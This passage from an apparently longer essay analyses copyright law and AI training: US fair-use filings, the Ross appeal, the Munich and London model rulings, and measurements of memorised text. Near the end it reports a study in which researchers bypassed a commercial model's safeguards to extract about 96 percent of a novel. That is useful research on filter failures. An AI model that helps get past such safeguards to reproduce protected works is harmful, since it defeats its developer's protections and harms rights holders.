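The Office's argument combines a point about perfect copies with one about speed and scale. The perfect copies are in the dataset, and someone who owns a novel has a perfect copy too, so the fair comparison is between the reader's memory and the model's weights. How far those differ depends on how much of a particular book the model can reproduce, which varies a great deal. The point about speed and scale is harder to answer. It raises the same concern as the theory of market dilution, which the Office endorsed in the same report.

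The Office also chose its words to keep judges from treating a model as a human learner or a novel as ordinary data. In the technical chapter, it put "learns" in quotation marks when describing how a program adjusts a network's weights. In a footnote, it warned that books and articles are not merely "data" in the ordinary sense when they contain somebody's creative expression.

The Office released the report as a pre-publication version, and courts do not have to follow it. Within days of the release, President Trump removed Shira Perlmutter as Register of Copyrights, the head of the Office. She was still challenging her removal in September 2026.

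### Reading and payment

Trump said in July 2025, at the launch of his administration's AI plan, that nobody could run a successful AI programme if they had to pay for every article or book it read or studied. He said that a person who reads a book gains knowledge without breaking copyright law and that AI should be able to use knowledge in the same way, but that plagiarising an article would still be wrong.

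This is partly an argument about fairness and partly about whether payment is practical. Anthropic's settlement, which came to about $3,000 a book, can be used to test the second part. A teenager who had to pay that much for permission to study a collection of short stories would not study it, which is a good reason to let people learn from books without a licence. A company with 10 million subscribers could recover the same fee by charging each of them three hundredths of a cent.

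But a company that paid $3,000 for each of seven million books, roughly the number Anthropic downloaded, would owe $21 billion, which a few firms could afford but a start-up could not. The settlement also ended a piracy claim, so ordinary licences might cost far less. Trump's practical objection therefore depends on the price per work and the size of the developer, and comparing AI to a reader doesn't help determine either.

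In March 2026 the White House published a policy framework stating that training on copyrighted material does not in itself violate copyright law. It also encouraged Congress to consider ways for rights holders to license their work collectively, but suggested that Congress should not say when a licence is necessary.

### What the Justice Department argued

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) argues this position in court. A federal statute lets the department explain the government's interest in any pending case without the judge's permission. The department filed the statement on 1 September 2026 in the litigation brought by *The New York Times*, other publishers and authors against OpenAI and Microsoft.

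Some of the department's reasons have little to do with copyright. It argued that rules that slow American AI companies would help foreign rivals and weaken national security. It also said that if developers had to pay for licences, only the largest technology companies might be able to afford them, and most of the fees would go to old media companies with big archives. Unlike Trump, it took no position on whether licensing on that scale would be feasible.

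Its copyright argument has four steps:

1. OpenAI gathers texts, trains models on them and then answers users' requests. Each stage may raise its own copyright question, and the department addressed only training.
2. A newspaper publishes an article to inform or entertain readers. A developer copies it so that a model can pick up patterns in language. These purposes are so different that the copying is highly transformative.
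3. Training shows nothing to the public, so the copies made for it cannot replace an article that somebody would otherwise have bought.
4. If a model's answer competes with an article without taking any protected expression, copyright law does not recognise the harm. If an answer does reproduce an article, a court should judge that answer separately.

The department said Chhabria was wrong to treat training and everything people later do with a model as one continuous use. It called his discussion of dilution "deeply flawed" and pointed out that the parties had not properly briefed the issue. It also told the court not to defer to the Copyright Office's similar theory, citing *Loper Bright*, the 2024 Supreme Court decision that ended judicial deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

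### Testing the Didion example

Didion, who considered Hemingway the greatest influence on her writing, told *The Paris Review* in 1978 that she used to type out his stories to learn how the sentences worked. The department reasoned that if training and later writing are a single use, Didion should have been liable to Hemingway every time she published, because she had copied his work to train herself and her writing competed with other authors' work.

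Didion's copying is in one respect a better comparison than Alsup's schoolchildren. A child who reads a book makes no copy, so Alsup's critics could reply that people read while AI systems copy. Didion copied Hemingway word for word, then wrote books that took nothing protected from him, and few people would want her to pay him for them. Her example shows that copying to learn can be innocent, even when the learner goes on to compete with the author.

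The view that Didion did nothing wrong is only an intuition, since Hemingway never sued her and no judge ruled on the question. People who share it may have different reasons, and those reasons lead to different results for OpenAI.

| Reason for excusing Didion | Does it apply to OpenAI's training? |
|---|---|
| Her published work took none of Hemingway's protected expression | To many outputs, though the *Times* alleges that the models can reproduce parts of its articles |
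| She made the copies for private study | No, the company made them to build a commercial product |
| She copied some stories by one writer | No |
| Her books did him no noticeable harm | That depends on evidence about lost sales |
| Making her pay might have put off a young writer | Not directly, though the cost could deter small developers or reach users |

The department also overstated what Chhabria's reasoning would mean for Didion. He considered competition from a model's output when deciding whether the original copying was fair, but he did not say that every competing work infringes copyright. Under his approach, Hemingway could have sued over the typed pages, and a judge would have considered why Didion typed them and how this affected the market for his stories. She would almost certainly have won, because she published five novels and Chhabria had said that a single vaguely similar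 book rarely does much damage.

The department's remaining objection is that Chhabria set no threshold, the same problem that arises with the student who photocopies a thriller. This supports setting a clear threshold, but it doesn't prove that competition should never count.

In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, ruled against an oil company whose scientists had copied in order to learn. They had photocopied articles from research journals to keep in their files. The court held that this was not fair use, partly because Texaco could have bought a licence through a clearing house. The judges added that they were not deciding the case of an individual who copies for personal research, and that such a person, a description that fits Didion fairly well, might well not infringe. The Copyright Alliance (2026) cites *Texaco*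 in its brief supporting the authors and publishers.

*Texaco* concerned paper copies that scientists kept for reference, so it doesn't decide whether training is transformative. It does show that the fact that a person was learning has never been a complete defence, especially for a company that copies systematically. A judge who wants a human comparison for OpenAI could choose the teenager typing out Hemingway or Texaco's copying for its scientists. The Texaco comparison is closer in at least one way, because a business organised the copying.

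Didion was also one person, and nobody could copy her skill, which died with her in 2021. If a hundred magazines had wanted an essay from her in the same week, almost all of them would have had to wait or hire someone else. OpenAI trains a model once and can then run thousands of instances for paying customers. The New York case also involves far more works than Didion copied. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reports that the publishers are asserting rights in 10.8 million works.

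The example would be closer to AI training if Didion had typed out the collected works of every living American writer, then built a machine that could produce passable fiction in any of their styles and rented it to anyone for $20 a month. Some people would still say that she owed nothing, because nobody owns a style and the machine might help many people write. Others would want to know how much those writers lost. The department chose the original example because it produces much less disagreement, which is also why it doesn't help a judge much with the harder version.

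### A learner in training and a tool in use

Another difference is that Didion made the copies, learned from them and wrote the books herself. With a language model, OpenAI makes the copies, the training program adjusts the model's weights and a user asks for the text. The department's comparison puts the model in Didion's place for the copying and learning, but puts the user there for the writing.

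When the department discusses training, it calls the articles "learning material" and says the developer is "teaching" the model, but when it discusses outputs, it calls the model a "sophisticated tool" that people use to write stories, songs and film scripts. It notes that people create original works using language models, and that writers at the *Times* use them to plan and edit articles. It also mentions a former physics teacher who used a model to help write a critique of the newspaper's reporting on data centres and water.

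Both descriptions, learner and tool, could be accurate. A tool can be made by a process that resembles learning, as with a sniffer dog trained for police work. But each description brings a rule that favours the developer. Learners may study what they like without paying, and toolmakers are often not responsible for what customers do with the tool. Using the first description for training and the second for output frees the developer from responsibility at both stages, and neither comparison has to justify the whole result.

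If the department had consistently compared the model to a human learner, it would have had to treat the model as the author of what it writes. Readers would then be buying the work of an author that can write for millions of people at once, and that scale would be hard to ignore. If the department had consistently compared the model to a tool, the Didion example would no longer have been relevant. The relevant precedents would have been cases about companies that copied protected works to build useful products. Several of those companies won, so the tool comparison would probably have been the stronger choice.

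### Training and output as separate uses

The department made that argument, which does not depend on a comparison with a person. In *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), the Supreme Court held that judges must look at the specific use alleged to infringe, since the same copying may be fair for one purpose and unfair for another. In its 1984 ruling on taping television, which Alsup had cited, the court also warned that reselling the recordings might be different.

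*Authors Guild v. Google* (2015) is the closest precedent. Google had scanned millions of books, let the public search them, displayed short snippets of text in the results and allowed libraries to download copies of the books they had supplied. The Second Circuit analysed search, snippets and downloads separately and approved all three. It accepted that snippets might cause some loss of sales, as long as they did not offer a significant substitute for the book. The department wants the New York court to treat training as a separate use too, one that offers readers no text.

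This is a serious argument, but separating the uses helps OpenAI less than the department suggests. Google's scanning was lawful because of what it made possible. A court that looked only at the scanning would see a company copying millions of books for no apparent reason. Similarly, a judge has to consider what the finished model can do before calling training transformative.

The department argues that possible competition from future outputs is "simply not relevant" to training, but a few pages later it counts the stories, songs and film scripts that people can produce with models as benefits of training. For this it relies on the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Google v. Oracle*, which let judges weigh public benefits under the fourth factor. It is difficult to see why the benefits of later use should count when judging training but the harms should not.

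The department could reply that the law recognises only one kind of market harm, the substitution of protected expression, but many kinds of benefit. That may be correct as a reading of the cases. But the reply relies on the old rule that copyright does not forbid competition, which Alsup also relied on. Separating training from output would then add little, because harm from non-infringing outputs would be irrelevant however many uses the judge counted.

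Supporters of AI companies disagree about what counts as a separate use. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), filed in the same litigation, argues that obtaining training texts from unsavoury sources belongs under the fourth fair use factor and is not a separate use. Alsup had treated building a pirated library as a use of its own, and that cost Anthropic $1.5 billion. Sag would also measure transformativeness by a system's outputs under realistic conditions, which fits poorly with a strict separation between training and output.

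### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

Four weeks after the department filed its statement, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, ruled on AI training in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026). Ross Intelligence, a start-up that has since closed, had built a search engine that competed with Thomson Reuters's Westlaw and answered plain-language legal questions with passages from judicial opinions. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves, writing for the court, paid little attention to whether machines learn like people.

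Judicial opinions are free for anyone to copy, and Ross had about ten million of them. It also needed examples of good answers, so it hired a contractor, whose writers produced about 25,000 memos. Each memo had a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, which the writers labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. Ross used the memos to train its program to match questions with answers. To write the questions quickly, the contractor's staff worked from Westlaw's headnotes, the short statements of legal points that Thomson Reuters's editors place above each opinion.

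Ross's own expert identified 2,830 headnotes that closely resembled the memo questions and differed from the opinions. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, reviewed them and found that no reasonable juror could doubt that 2,243 had been copied. People did this copying before any machine learning took place. A law student who paraphrased the same headnotes as closely for a rival company's study guide could not have escaped liability by calling it part of learning the law.

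On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit upheld the ruling against Ross. Montgomery-Reeves wrote that despite appearances this was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The headnotes were original enough for copyright, and Ross had used them for a very similar purpose to compete directly with Westlaw. She noted that Ross had advertised its service against Westlaw's and that some law firms had switched. In a footnote she explained learning in technical terms, as a program getting better at recognising which outputs go with which inputs.

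Ross's lawyer, Mark Davies, had made an argument closer to the human comparison. According to the transcript of the 11 June 2026 hearing in the Third Circuit's *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (2026), he said that the company had taught its machine "how to think like a lawyer" and that the machine had needed only 0.08 percent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, about 22,400, to learn to answer any legal question. Judge L. Felipe Restrepo asked how this was transformative from the user's point of view. Davies conceded that the two services were the same "at some level" for somebody looking for a case.

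The judges were more interested in what Ross's staff could have done. Davies relied on the rulings that had let companies copy a games console's code. Judge Emil Bove replied that those companies had to copy because humans cannot read that kind of code, whereas "Ross employees could read the opinions". Davies had already agreed, when Montgomery-Reeves asked, that Ross could have written its questions from the same opinions. He answered that fair use does not require strict necessity and that start-ups have to move fast, which Bove said sounded very commercial.

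Bove's comparison also involves people, but it is more limited than the Didion one. He asked whether human readers could have obtained the free material without copying the protected material, not whether the machine resembled a reader. In Ross's case human readers plainly could have, which made the headnotes a shortcut.

The answer is less clear for a language model. A developer's employees could read every novel in the training set and still have no way to give a model the same fluency. This helps the developer, because it had a stronger need to copy than Ross did. It may also hurt the developer, because what it needs includes the protected expression. Chhabria distinguished the console cases for that reason.

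Both sides will try to use the decision. Before the ruling, Ross sent the Third Circuit the Justice Department's statement, and Thomson Reuters replied that it did not support Ross's defence, as Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross* reports. According to the opinion, Ross's program was not generative, meaning it returned existing passages and wrote nothing new. But copyright lawyers expect parties in other AI cases to test the court's reasoning almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Publishers can cite the importance the court gave to similar purpose and direct competition, while OpenAI and Microsoft can cite the difference between search and writing.

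### The filings before Judge Stein

The next test is in Manhattan, where the Authors Guild sued OpenAI in September 2023 and the *Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. In April 2025 a dozen similar cases were combined before Judge Sidney Stein, and in September 2026 the parties asked him to decide fair use and related claims without a trial.

According to Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, OpenAI and Microsoft say that the models "learn" from the works and don't reproduce them, while the publishers say that the companies copied the works without a licence to make competing products. Law360's *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use* reports that Microsoft asked for judgment on the training of the model behind its Copilot assistant. The defendants use "learn" to liken training to reading, whereas the publishers describe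 training as commercial copying and don't compare the models to students.

Both sides use metaphors. Sag criticises "vague assertions" that models "absorb" the expressive value of books. "Learns" suggests that a model keeps a book's ideas but not its wording, while "absorbs" suggests that it takes in everything. A judge cannot tell from either word how much of a given article a user can get out of the model, but experts can measure this.

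Some of OpenAI's supporters avoid comparing AI with people. Rijo reports that the Computer and Communications Industry Association says developers analyse the works and do not copy them "to be consumed or distributed". On this view, training is closer to a linguist counting words than to a young novelist learning from books. Critics cannot answer this argument by listing the ways a model differs from a child, but its supporters still have to address the effect on the market.

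On the other side, the Copyright Alliance argues that training serves no transformative purpose, that it is a mistake to rely on *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, and that a working market for training licences already exists. The talent agency Creative Artists Agency and the Human Consent Foundation also told Stein that such licences are workable, in a brief that the actor Cate Blanchett and the director Steven Soderbergh joined. Sag thinks licensing content on the scale of the internet is impossible. Trump made the same practical objection, and evidence about prices and existing deals should matter more in judging it than how people read.

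On 30 October OpenAI published excerpts from 20 briefs, including the Justice Department's statement, under the title "Fair use benefits everyone". One excerpt came from Sag, whose brief, according to Hendrix, supports neither party. Sag calls market dilution speculative but allows that "indirect expressive substitution" may count as harm in appropriate circumstances, which leaves a little room for a kind of claim the department wants to rule out.

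OpenAI did not quote the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and also supports neither side. The foundation thinks that training the models behind ChatGPT was likely fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers likely is not. ChatGPT can answer like a person who learned a subject years ago or like a person who reads out somebody else's article on request.

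Stein accepted the outside briefs on 6 November 2026 and had not ruled on fair use by mid-November. The losing side can appeal to the Second Circuit, whose precedents include *Texaco* and *Authors Guild v. Google*.

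## Models compared to people with perfect recall: copyright rulings in Munich and London

In *Bartz*, Judge Alsup assumed that Anthropic's models had memorised the plaintiffs' books, but he still ruled for the company on training because software kept the text from reaching users. He did not have to decide whether a model that can reproduce a book is itself an unlawful copy, even if it never does so. Two European courts ruled on that question a week apart in November 2025. The London court found no copy of Getty Images' photographs in an image model, while the Munich court found the lyrics of nine German songs in the models behind ChatGPT.

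### Why a memory is not a copy

A woman who can recite the first Harry Potter novel owes J. K. Rowling nothing for knowing it, but she would need permission to write it out and sell it, or to perform it for an audience. In the US, her memory does not count as a copy because the Copyright Act defines "copies" as material objects that hold a work stably enough for people to perceive, reproduce or communicate it, directly or with the help of a machine.

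Nobody takes the definition to cover her memory, though read literally it might, because a brain is a material object, her memory is stable, and she can communicate the novel from it. There are good reasons not to read it literally. No one else can get at the novel in her head, she cannot sell it without reciting it, and it dies with her, so her memory doesn't lose Rowling any readers until she writes the novel down or performs it. US judges can also order the destruction of infringing copies, and nobody would want them to have that power over a memory. And since people don't choose what they remember, making them liable for it would in effect make them liable for reading.

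Most of these reasons don't apply to a file of model weights. A company can copy or publish the file, and everyone who downloads it gets whatever text it contains. A judge can order the company to delete the file without hurting anyone.

The last reason still partly holds, because every model memorises some of its training data, as the Authors Alliance's *On Memorization* (2026) stresses. If every memorised fragment counted as an unlawful copy, nobody could lawfully train a model on protected works without a licence or a defence such as fair use. But a developer has more control over how much its model memorises than a reader has over their own memory, because it can change the training data or procedure.

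In *Bartz*, Alsup compared models to people with perfect recall when he imagined a person who memorises all the modern classics. He did not use the word "savant", which comes from commentary such as Maas's survey of AI metaphors. The Copyright Office argued against the comparison because people keep only imperfect impressions of what they read. The courts in Munich and London based their rulings on statutory definitions and evidence about particular models.

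The technical term "memorization" encourages the comparison between models and people. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, regret that it sounds like what a student does before an exam. Mark Lemley is a law professor who has represented AI companies, including Meta and Anthropic in the two California cases, and A. Feder Cooper is a computer scientist.

### Nine songs in Munich

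GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. The songs included "Atemlos", "Männer" and "Über den Wolken", according to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*. GEMA said that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had memorised the lyrics, and that ChatGPT returned them largely word for word in response to simple requests.

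German copyright law gives authors control over reproduction and implements a 2001 EU directive that covers reproduction "by any means and in any form, in whole or in part". That wording makes it hard to argue that a copy must be recognizable as one. According to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the Munich Regional Court held on 11 November 2025 that the song lyrics in dispute were reproducibly contained in OpenAI's models. The judges found two separate reproductions, one in the models' weights and one in the answers users received.

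The Munich court reached its finding about the weights by comparing the training texts with the outputs. OpenAI replied that its models hold only statistical correlations. Norton Rose Fulbright's *A landmark decision in Munich* reports that the court rejected this argument and held OpenAI, rather than the users who typed the requests, responsible for the outputs because OpenAI had chosen the architecture and the training data. The maker of an ordinary tool can often blame a customer for misusing it, but that defence is much weaker when the customer asks for a song's lyrics and the product supplies them.

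OpenAI also relied on the exception for text and data mining, which permits copying to analyse texts for patterns, trends and correlations. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, explains that the court applied the exception to the copies made while assembling training data, but not to the training of the model itself. The distinction makes sense if the trained model contains the lyrics as well as information about them. A linguist who counts how often German songwriters use the word "Nacht" is mining the songs, but one who also keeps the full text of "Atemlos" in a usable form has gone beyond analysis.

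The court upheld GEMA's claims for an injunction, information and damages. It dismissed a claim that ChatGPT had harmed the authors' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). Bar and Bench's *Law and ChatGPT*, which relies on a machine translation of the judgment, reports that the judges found OpenAI at least negligent because it had known about memorisation since 2021, and refused to give it six months to comply.

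*Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*, a post on the law blog TechnoLlama, objects to the court's language of storage. It argues that the model's ability to reproduce the work should matter instead, because authors have an exclusive right over reproduction but not over memorisation. The objection changes little here, because ChatGPT did reproduce the lyrics. It would matter a great deal for a model that had memorised a song but never reproduced it. The case was pending before the Higher Regional Court in Munich in September 2026.

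### Stable Diffusion in London

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI, a UK company whose Stable Diffusion model makes images from written descriptions. Getty originally accused Stability of direct copying but dropped that claim at the end of the trial because the evidence did not support it. Its remaining copyright claim was for secondary infringement, which in UK law covers people who import or deal in infringing copies, such as a trader who imports pirated DVDs.

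Getty had to prove that Stability had imported or dealt in the model, that the model was both an "article" and an "infringing copy", and that Stability knew or had reason to believe this. Under the UK's 1988 copyright act, an imported article is an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty's argument went as follows:

1. Stability trained the model abroad and copied Getty's photographs in the process.
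2. If it had done the same thing in the UK, it would have infringed copyright.
3. The model is therefore an infringing copy, whether or not any photograph remains in it.

Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected the third step on 4 November 2025. She accepted that an article can be intangible, so a model was not excluded for being software, but she held that an infringing copy has to be a copy. According to the passage that Wiggin (2025) quotes, exposure to the photographs changed the weights during training, but the weights did not store the photographs and were "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt".

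An example shows why her reading is attractive. Suppose a historian in Canada photocopies ten library books without permission and uses them to write an original history of Toronto. The photocopies may infringe, but a London bookshop that imports the history is not selling infringing copies, even though unlawful copying was part of making it. The wording of the act supports Getty, however, because it refers to the making of the article and does not expressly mention what remains in it afterwards.

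William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI* points out that Getty never said Stable Diffusion stored its photographs, which explains much of the difference from the Munich ruling. Smith had no competing evidence on storage to resolve.

Early versions of Stable Diffusion often put watermarks into their images, and Getty won a limited trade mark claim as a result. A&O Shearman's *AI models trained abroad do not infringe when deployed in the UK* attributes the watermarks to memorisation and overfitting, meaning that a model fits its training examples so closely that it repeats their quirks. A model could easily retain a watermark without retaining the photographs that carry it, because the watermark appears on a vast number of photographs while a given photograph may appear only once in the training data.

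The model's size supports the same conclusion. Lemley and Cooper quote Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability, who said in 2022 that his company had compressed two billion images into a file of two to four gigabytes. Even at four gigabytes, that is two bytes per image, about enough to store two letters. Stable Diffusion therefore cannot hold all its training images, but it can hold a few, and researchers have extracted some.

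Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on 16 December. In *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), she called the meaning of "infringing copy" for an AI model a novel question on which "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ". She also had the order record that Getty had fought its direct copying claims to the end and then abandoned them, so that nobody could later suggest she had decided them. On appeal, Getty argues that an infringing copy need not involve an actual copy, according to Tobitt (2025) in *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is 'damp squib'*. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty was due to put this argument to the Court of Appeal in 2026.

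### How far the two rulings conflict

| | GEMA v. OpenAI, Munich | Getty Images v. Stability AI, London |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Lyrics of nine songs | Photographs |
| Claim about the model | The lyrics are in the weights | Making the weights involved copying |
| Legal question | Is this a reproduction "in any form"? | Is this imported article an "infringing copy"? |
| Main evidence | Lyrics in answers to simple requests | No evidence that the weights stored photographs |
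| Finding | The weights reproduce the lyrics | The weights are not an infringing copy |

The rulings probably differ more because of the claims in each case than because German and English law define copying differently. The UK act also defines copying broadly, including storing a work in any medium by electronic means. If Getty had shown that a short request reliably produced one of its photographs, Smith would have faced a case like the one in Munich, and her finding that the model stored nothing would have been hard to reach.

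Smith treated the fact that weights consist of learned patterns as a reason to say they are not copies, but the same description did not help OpenAI in Munich. The Munich court has the better argument, at least for text that a model can reproduce whole. An MP3 file is a copy of a song even though it contains only numbers from which a player can rebuild the song.

The EU Court of Justice could settle the question for Germany, but the Munich court decided it did not need to refer the case. A Hungarian court did refer questions about AI in *Like Company v Google*. Like Company, which runs news websites, says Google used its articles to train Gemini and reproduced them in the chatbot's answers. On 3 November 2026 the EU court's adviser recommended in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) that the judges refuse to answer the two questions on training. According to the CJEU's *Conclusiones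 del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he saw no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on the articles. He discussed training anyway, including the status of the finished model, but warned that some of those views were provisional.

His main advice concerns a feature that fetches web pages while Gemini is answering. He thinks that retrieving and reusing news articles this way may infringe publishers' rights in some circumstances. A chatbot that does this is more like someone reading aloud from a newspaper than someone reciting from memory, so a judgment confined to this feature would not settle the Munich question. The opinion does not bind the judges, who had not yet ruled when he delivered it.

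### Is the book in the model?

In *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), Cooper and the law professor James Grimmelmann make the fullest case for the Munich court's view. They say that a model has memorised a text if someone can get a substantial part of that text back out of it, word for word or nearly so. Output in the style of Hemingway doesn't count, because the words are not his. A stock phrase that appears in thousands of books doesn't count either, because the model need not have got it from any one of them.

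Cooper and Grimmelmann then distinguish memorisation from what users see. Extraction happens when a user deliberately gets a model to produce a near-exact copy of a text, and regurgitation happens when the model produces one regardless of the user's intent. Both are symptoms of memorisation, which happens earlier, during training, and the model contains the text whether or not anyone ever prompts it to produce a copy. They conclude that such a model is a "copy" of the text in the statutory sense, but they take no position on whether the copy is lawful or who should win the pending lawsuits.

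When *The New York Times* showed in its 2023 complaint that ChatGPT could continue the newspaper's articles for hundreds of words, OpenAI called this misuse and said that the *Times* had manipulated the model. The economist Tyler Cowen mocked the lawsuit by arguing that a toothpick also contains the *Times*, because you could find any article by measuring the right part of the toothpick precisely enough and translating the number into English.

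However, you can only find an article on a toothpick if you already have the article, because the instructions for where to look contain all the information. With a language model, the instructions can be very short. Given only "Mr. and Mrs. Durs", Meta's Llama 3.1 70B continues with the opening of the first Harry Potter novel, as Lemley and Cooper show. Those letters contain almost none of the book, so the rest must come from the weights. A model that had never trained on the novel, or on quotations from it, would continue the same letters differently.

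Other scholars dispute the legal conclusion. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) argues that successful extraction does not necessarily show that a copy exists in the model. It also describes law professor Oren Bracha's objection that copyright protects expression and is not concerned with copying as a physical event. Bracha's objection has some force if a model never outputs its memorised text, because people don't read model weights for their expression, but less if the model will reproduce the text for anyone who asks. The paper's argument about extraction is strongest where the prompt is long or elaborate and weakest in the Harry Potter example.

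US courts have not yet decided the point. Some plaintiffs claimed that a model is an unlawful adaptation of everything in its training data, and judges generally rejected this. According to the Substack post *The rare bug is an existential threat*, Judge Chhabria said at a hearing in *Kadrey* that the claim would mean putting Llama next to Sarah Silverman's book and finding them similar, an idea he said made his head explode. Cooper and Grimmelmann's claim is narrower because it applies only to works that a model can reproduce.

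### Measuring memorisation

Researchers can measure how many works a model has memorized most precisely with open-weight models, which anyone can download, because they can read off the probability the model gives to each possible next token. In 2025, Lemley, Cooper and colleagues tested 13 such models on books from Books3, a collection that developers had used for training (*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*).

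They cut each book into overlapping passages of 100 tokens. They gave a model the first 50 tokens of a passage and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. This needs no actual output, because the probability of the whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(continuation) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

They counted a passage as memorised if this came to more than one half, which is a demanding test. If every token has the same probability p, then p⁵⁰ = 0.5, so p = 0.5^(1/50), or about 0.986. The model has to be 98.6 percent sure of the right token, on average, fifty times in a row. (The average here is a geometric mean, so a single token at 60 percent followed by 49 near-certainties would also pass.)

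| Average probability of the correct token | Chance of the exact 50-token continuation |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 95% |
| 98.6% | 50% |
| 95% | 7.7% |
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 70% | about 1 in 56 million |

The model in the earlier example gave "outside" a 70 percent chance of following "It is raining". That is a good prediction about English, but fifty such predictions in a row almost never reproduce a particular author's words. A model that passes the test has nearly always been trained on the passage.

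By this measure, Llama 3.1 70B, released in 2024, had memorised about 42 percent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and about 0.13 percent of *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, the first named plaintiff in the case against Meta. Lemley and colleagues found that even the largest models had not memorised most books, in whole or in part, though a few famous ones, such as *1984*, were memorised almost entirely. A later version of the research covers 50 books and 17 models.

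The threshold is a convention, and it can understate or overstate how easily users could get a book's text from the model. A passage with a 7.7 percent chance does not count as memorised, yet a user who asked 30 times would have about a 91 percent chance of getting it at least once. But each test begins by giving the model 50 tokens of the book, and people who can do that probably own the book.

The 42 percent figure also understates what the model can do when software removes chance. Normally a program picks each token at random according to its probability. If each of the 2,000 stretches of 50 tokens in a 100,000-token novel had an even chance of coming out right, the chance of getting the whole book in one attempt would be one half to the power of 2,000, which is effectively zero. But a program can also follow a fixed rule, such as always taking the most probable token, and then it will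 pick a token with a 98.6 percent probability every time.

Lemley and Cooper report that, with a fixed procedure, Llama 3.1 70B writes out nearly the whole first Harry Potter novel and produces the same text each time from the same prompt. The researchers compared the output with the British edition, and most of the differences in the printed sample passages are in formatting or between British and American usage.

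Commercial products are harder to test because users cannot see the weights and companies filter the output. Lemley and Cooper cite a January 2026 study by Ahmed, Cooper, Koyejo and Liang that tested four commercial models with the same novel. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced roughly 77 and 70 percent of it nearly verbatim, without any attempt to bypass their safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced about 96 percent once the researchers had bypassed its safeguards, while GPT-4.1 refused to continue after about 4 percent. Companies have since replaced all four models, but the study shows that filters can fail and that some developers' filters work much better than others'.

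### The reply that most works are barely memorised

AI companies can fairly answer that Harry Potter is an exception. Many web pages quote it, so its sentences may appear many times in a model's training data, while an ordinary novel may appear once. Consistent with this, Chhabria found in *Kadrey* that neither side's expert could get Llama to reproduce more than 50 words from any plaintiff's book.

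This is a good answer to the claim that a model is a copy of everything in its training data, but it makes large group lawsuits difficult. The Anthropic settlement covered 482,460 works. To decide whether a model contained each of them, a court would need 482,460 answers, which might differ between versions of the model. GEMA avoided the problem by suing over nine songs and getting the model to reproduce all nine. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Scholarship how courts should treat AI models memorization of some content* (2025) would make this a rule, requiring authors to prove that a model memorised a specific work by showing an infringing output.

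But the reply does not help the developer where a work *is* memorised. A shop with 9,999 lawful DVDs and one pirated film still has a pirated film. Lemley and Cooper explain that if a model legally contained a copy, creating the model would be an act of copying, and so would every download of its weights to a company's server, even if nobody ever asked for the text. In the US, a developer could still argue fair use. Under German law, OpenAI could rely only on narrower exceptions, and the court held that they did not apply.

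Lemley and Cooper expect US courts to take a functional approach, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. They call this unsatisfying as policy, but it fits the reasons for not applying copyright to human memory, which depend on whether anyone else can get at the text. Llama would easily count as containing a copy of the first Harry Potter novel. A model would probably not count as containing a copy of a passage that it produces only after someone types in the preceding paragraph and tries 30 times.

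Under this approach, the hardest cases depend on the software around the model. A company that runs its model on its own servers can block recitation, and is then somewhat like a savant who has promised never to recite. Whether that is enough depends on how reliably the block works, which researchers can test. A company that publishes its model's weights makes no such promise for the people who download them, and cannot take the weights back.

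Developers may worry more about being ordered to destroy copies than about damages. In Stanford Law School's *AI's Memorization Crisis*, Lemley is unsure whether a model contains a copy of a book or only instructions for making one on request. If judges decide that it contains a copy, authors could ask them to order that copy destroyed. Nobody knows how to find and remove one novel from billions of weights, so the developer might have to retrain the model from scratch. The Munich order is narrower and requires OpenAI to stop reproducing the nine lyrics and to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany.

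## Personal data in a model compared to a person's memory

GEMA could sue over nine songs because copyright gives songwriters rights in a particular text. Someone whose address or illness appears in the training data has no copyright in those facts. In Europe that person relies instead on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets people see, correct and sometimes delete the information organisations hold about them. Nobody has these rights against an acquaintance who remembers the same facts, so it matters whether a trained model is more like the acquaintance or the organisation's files.

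### Why the law leaves memory alone

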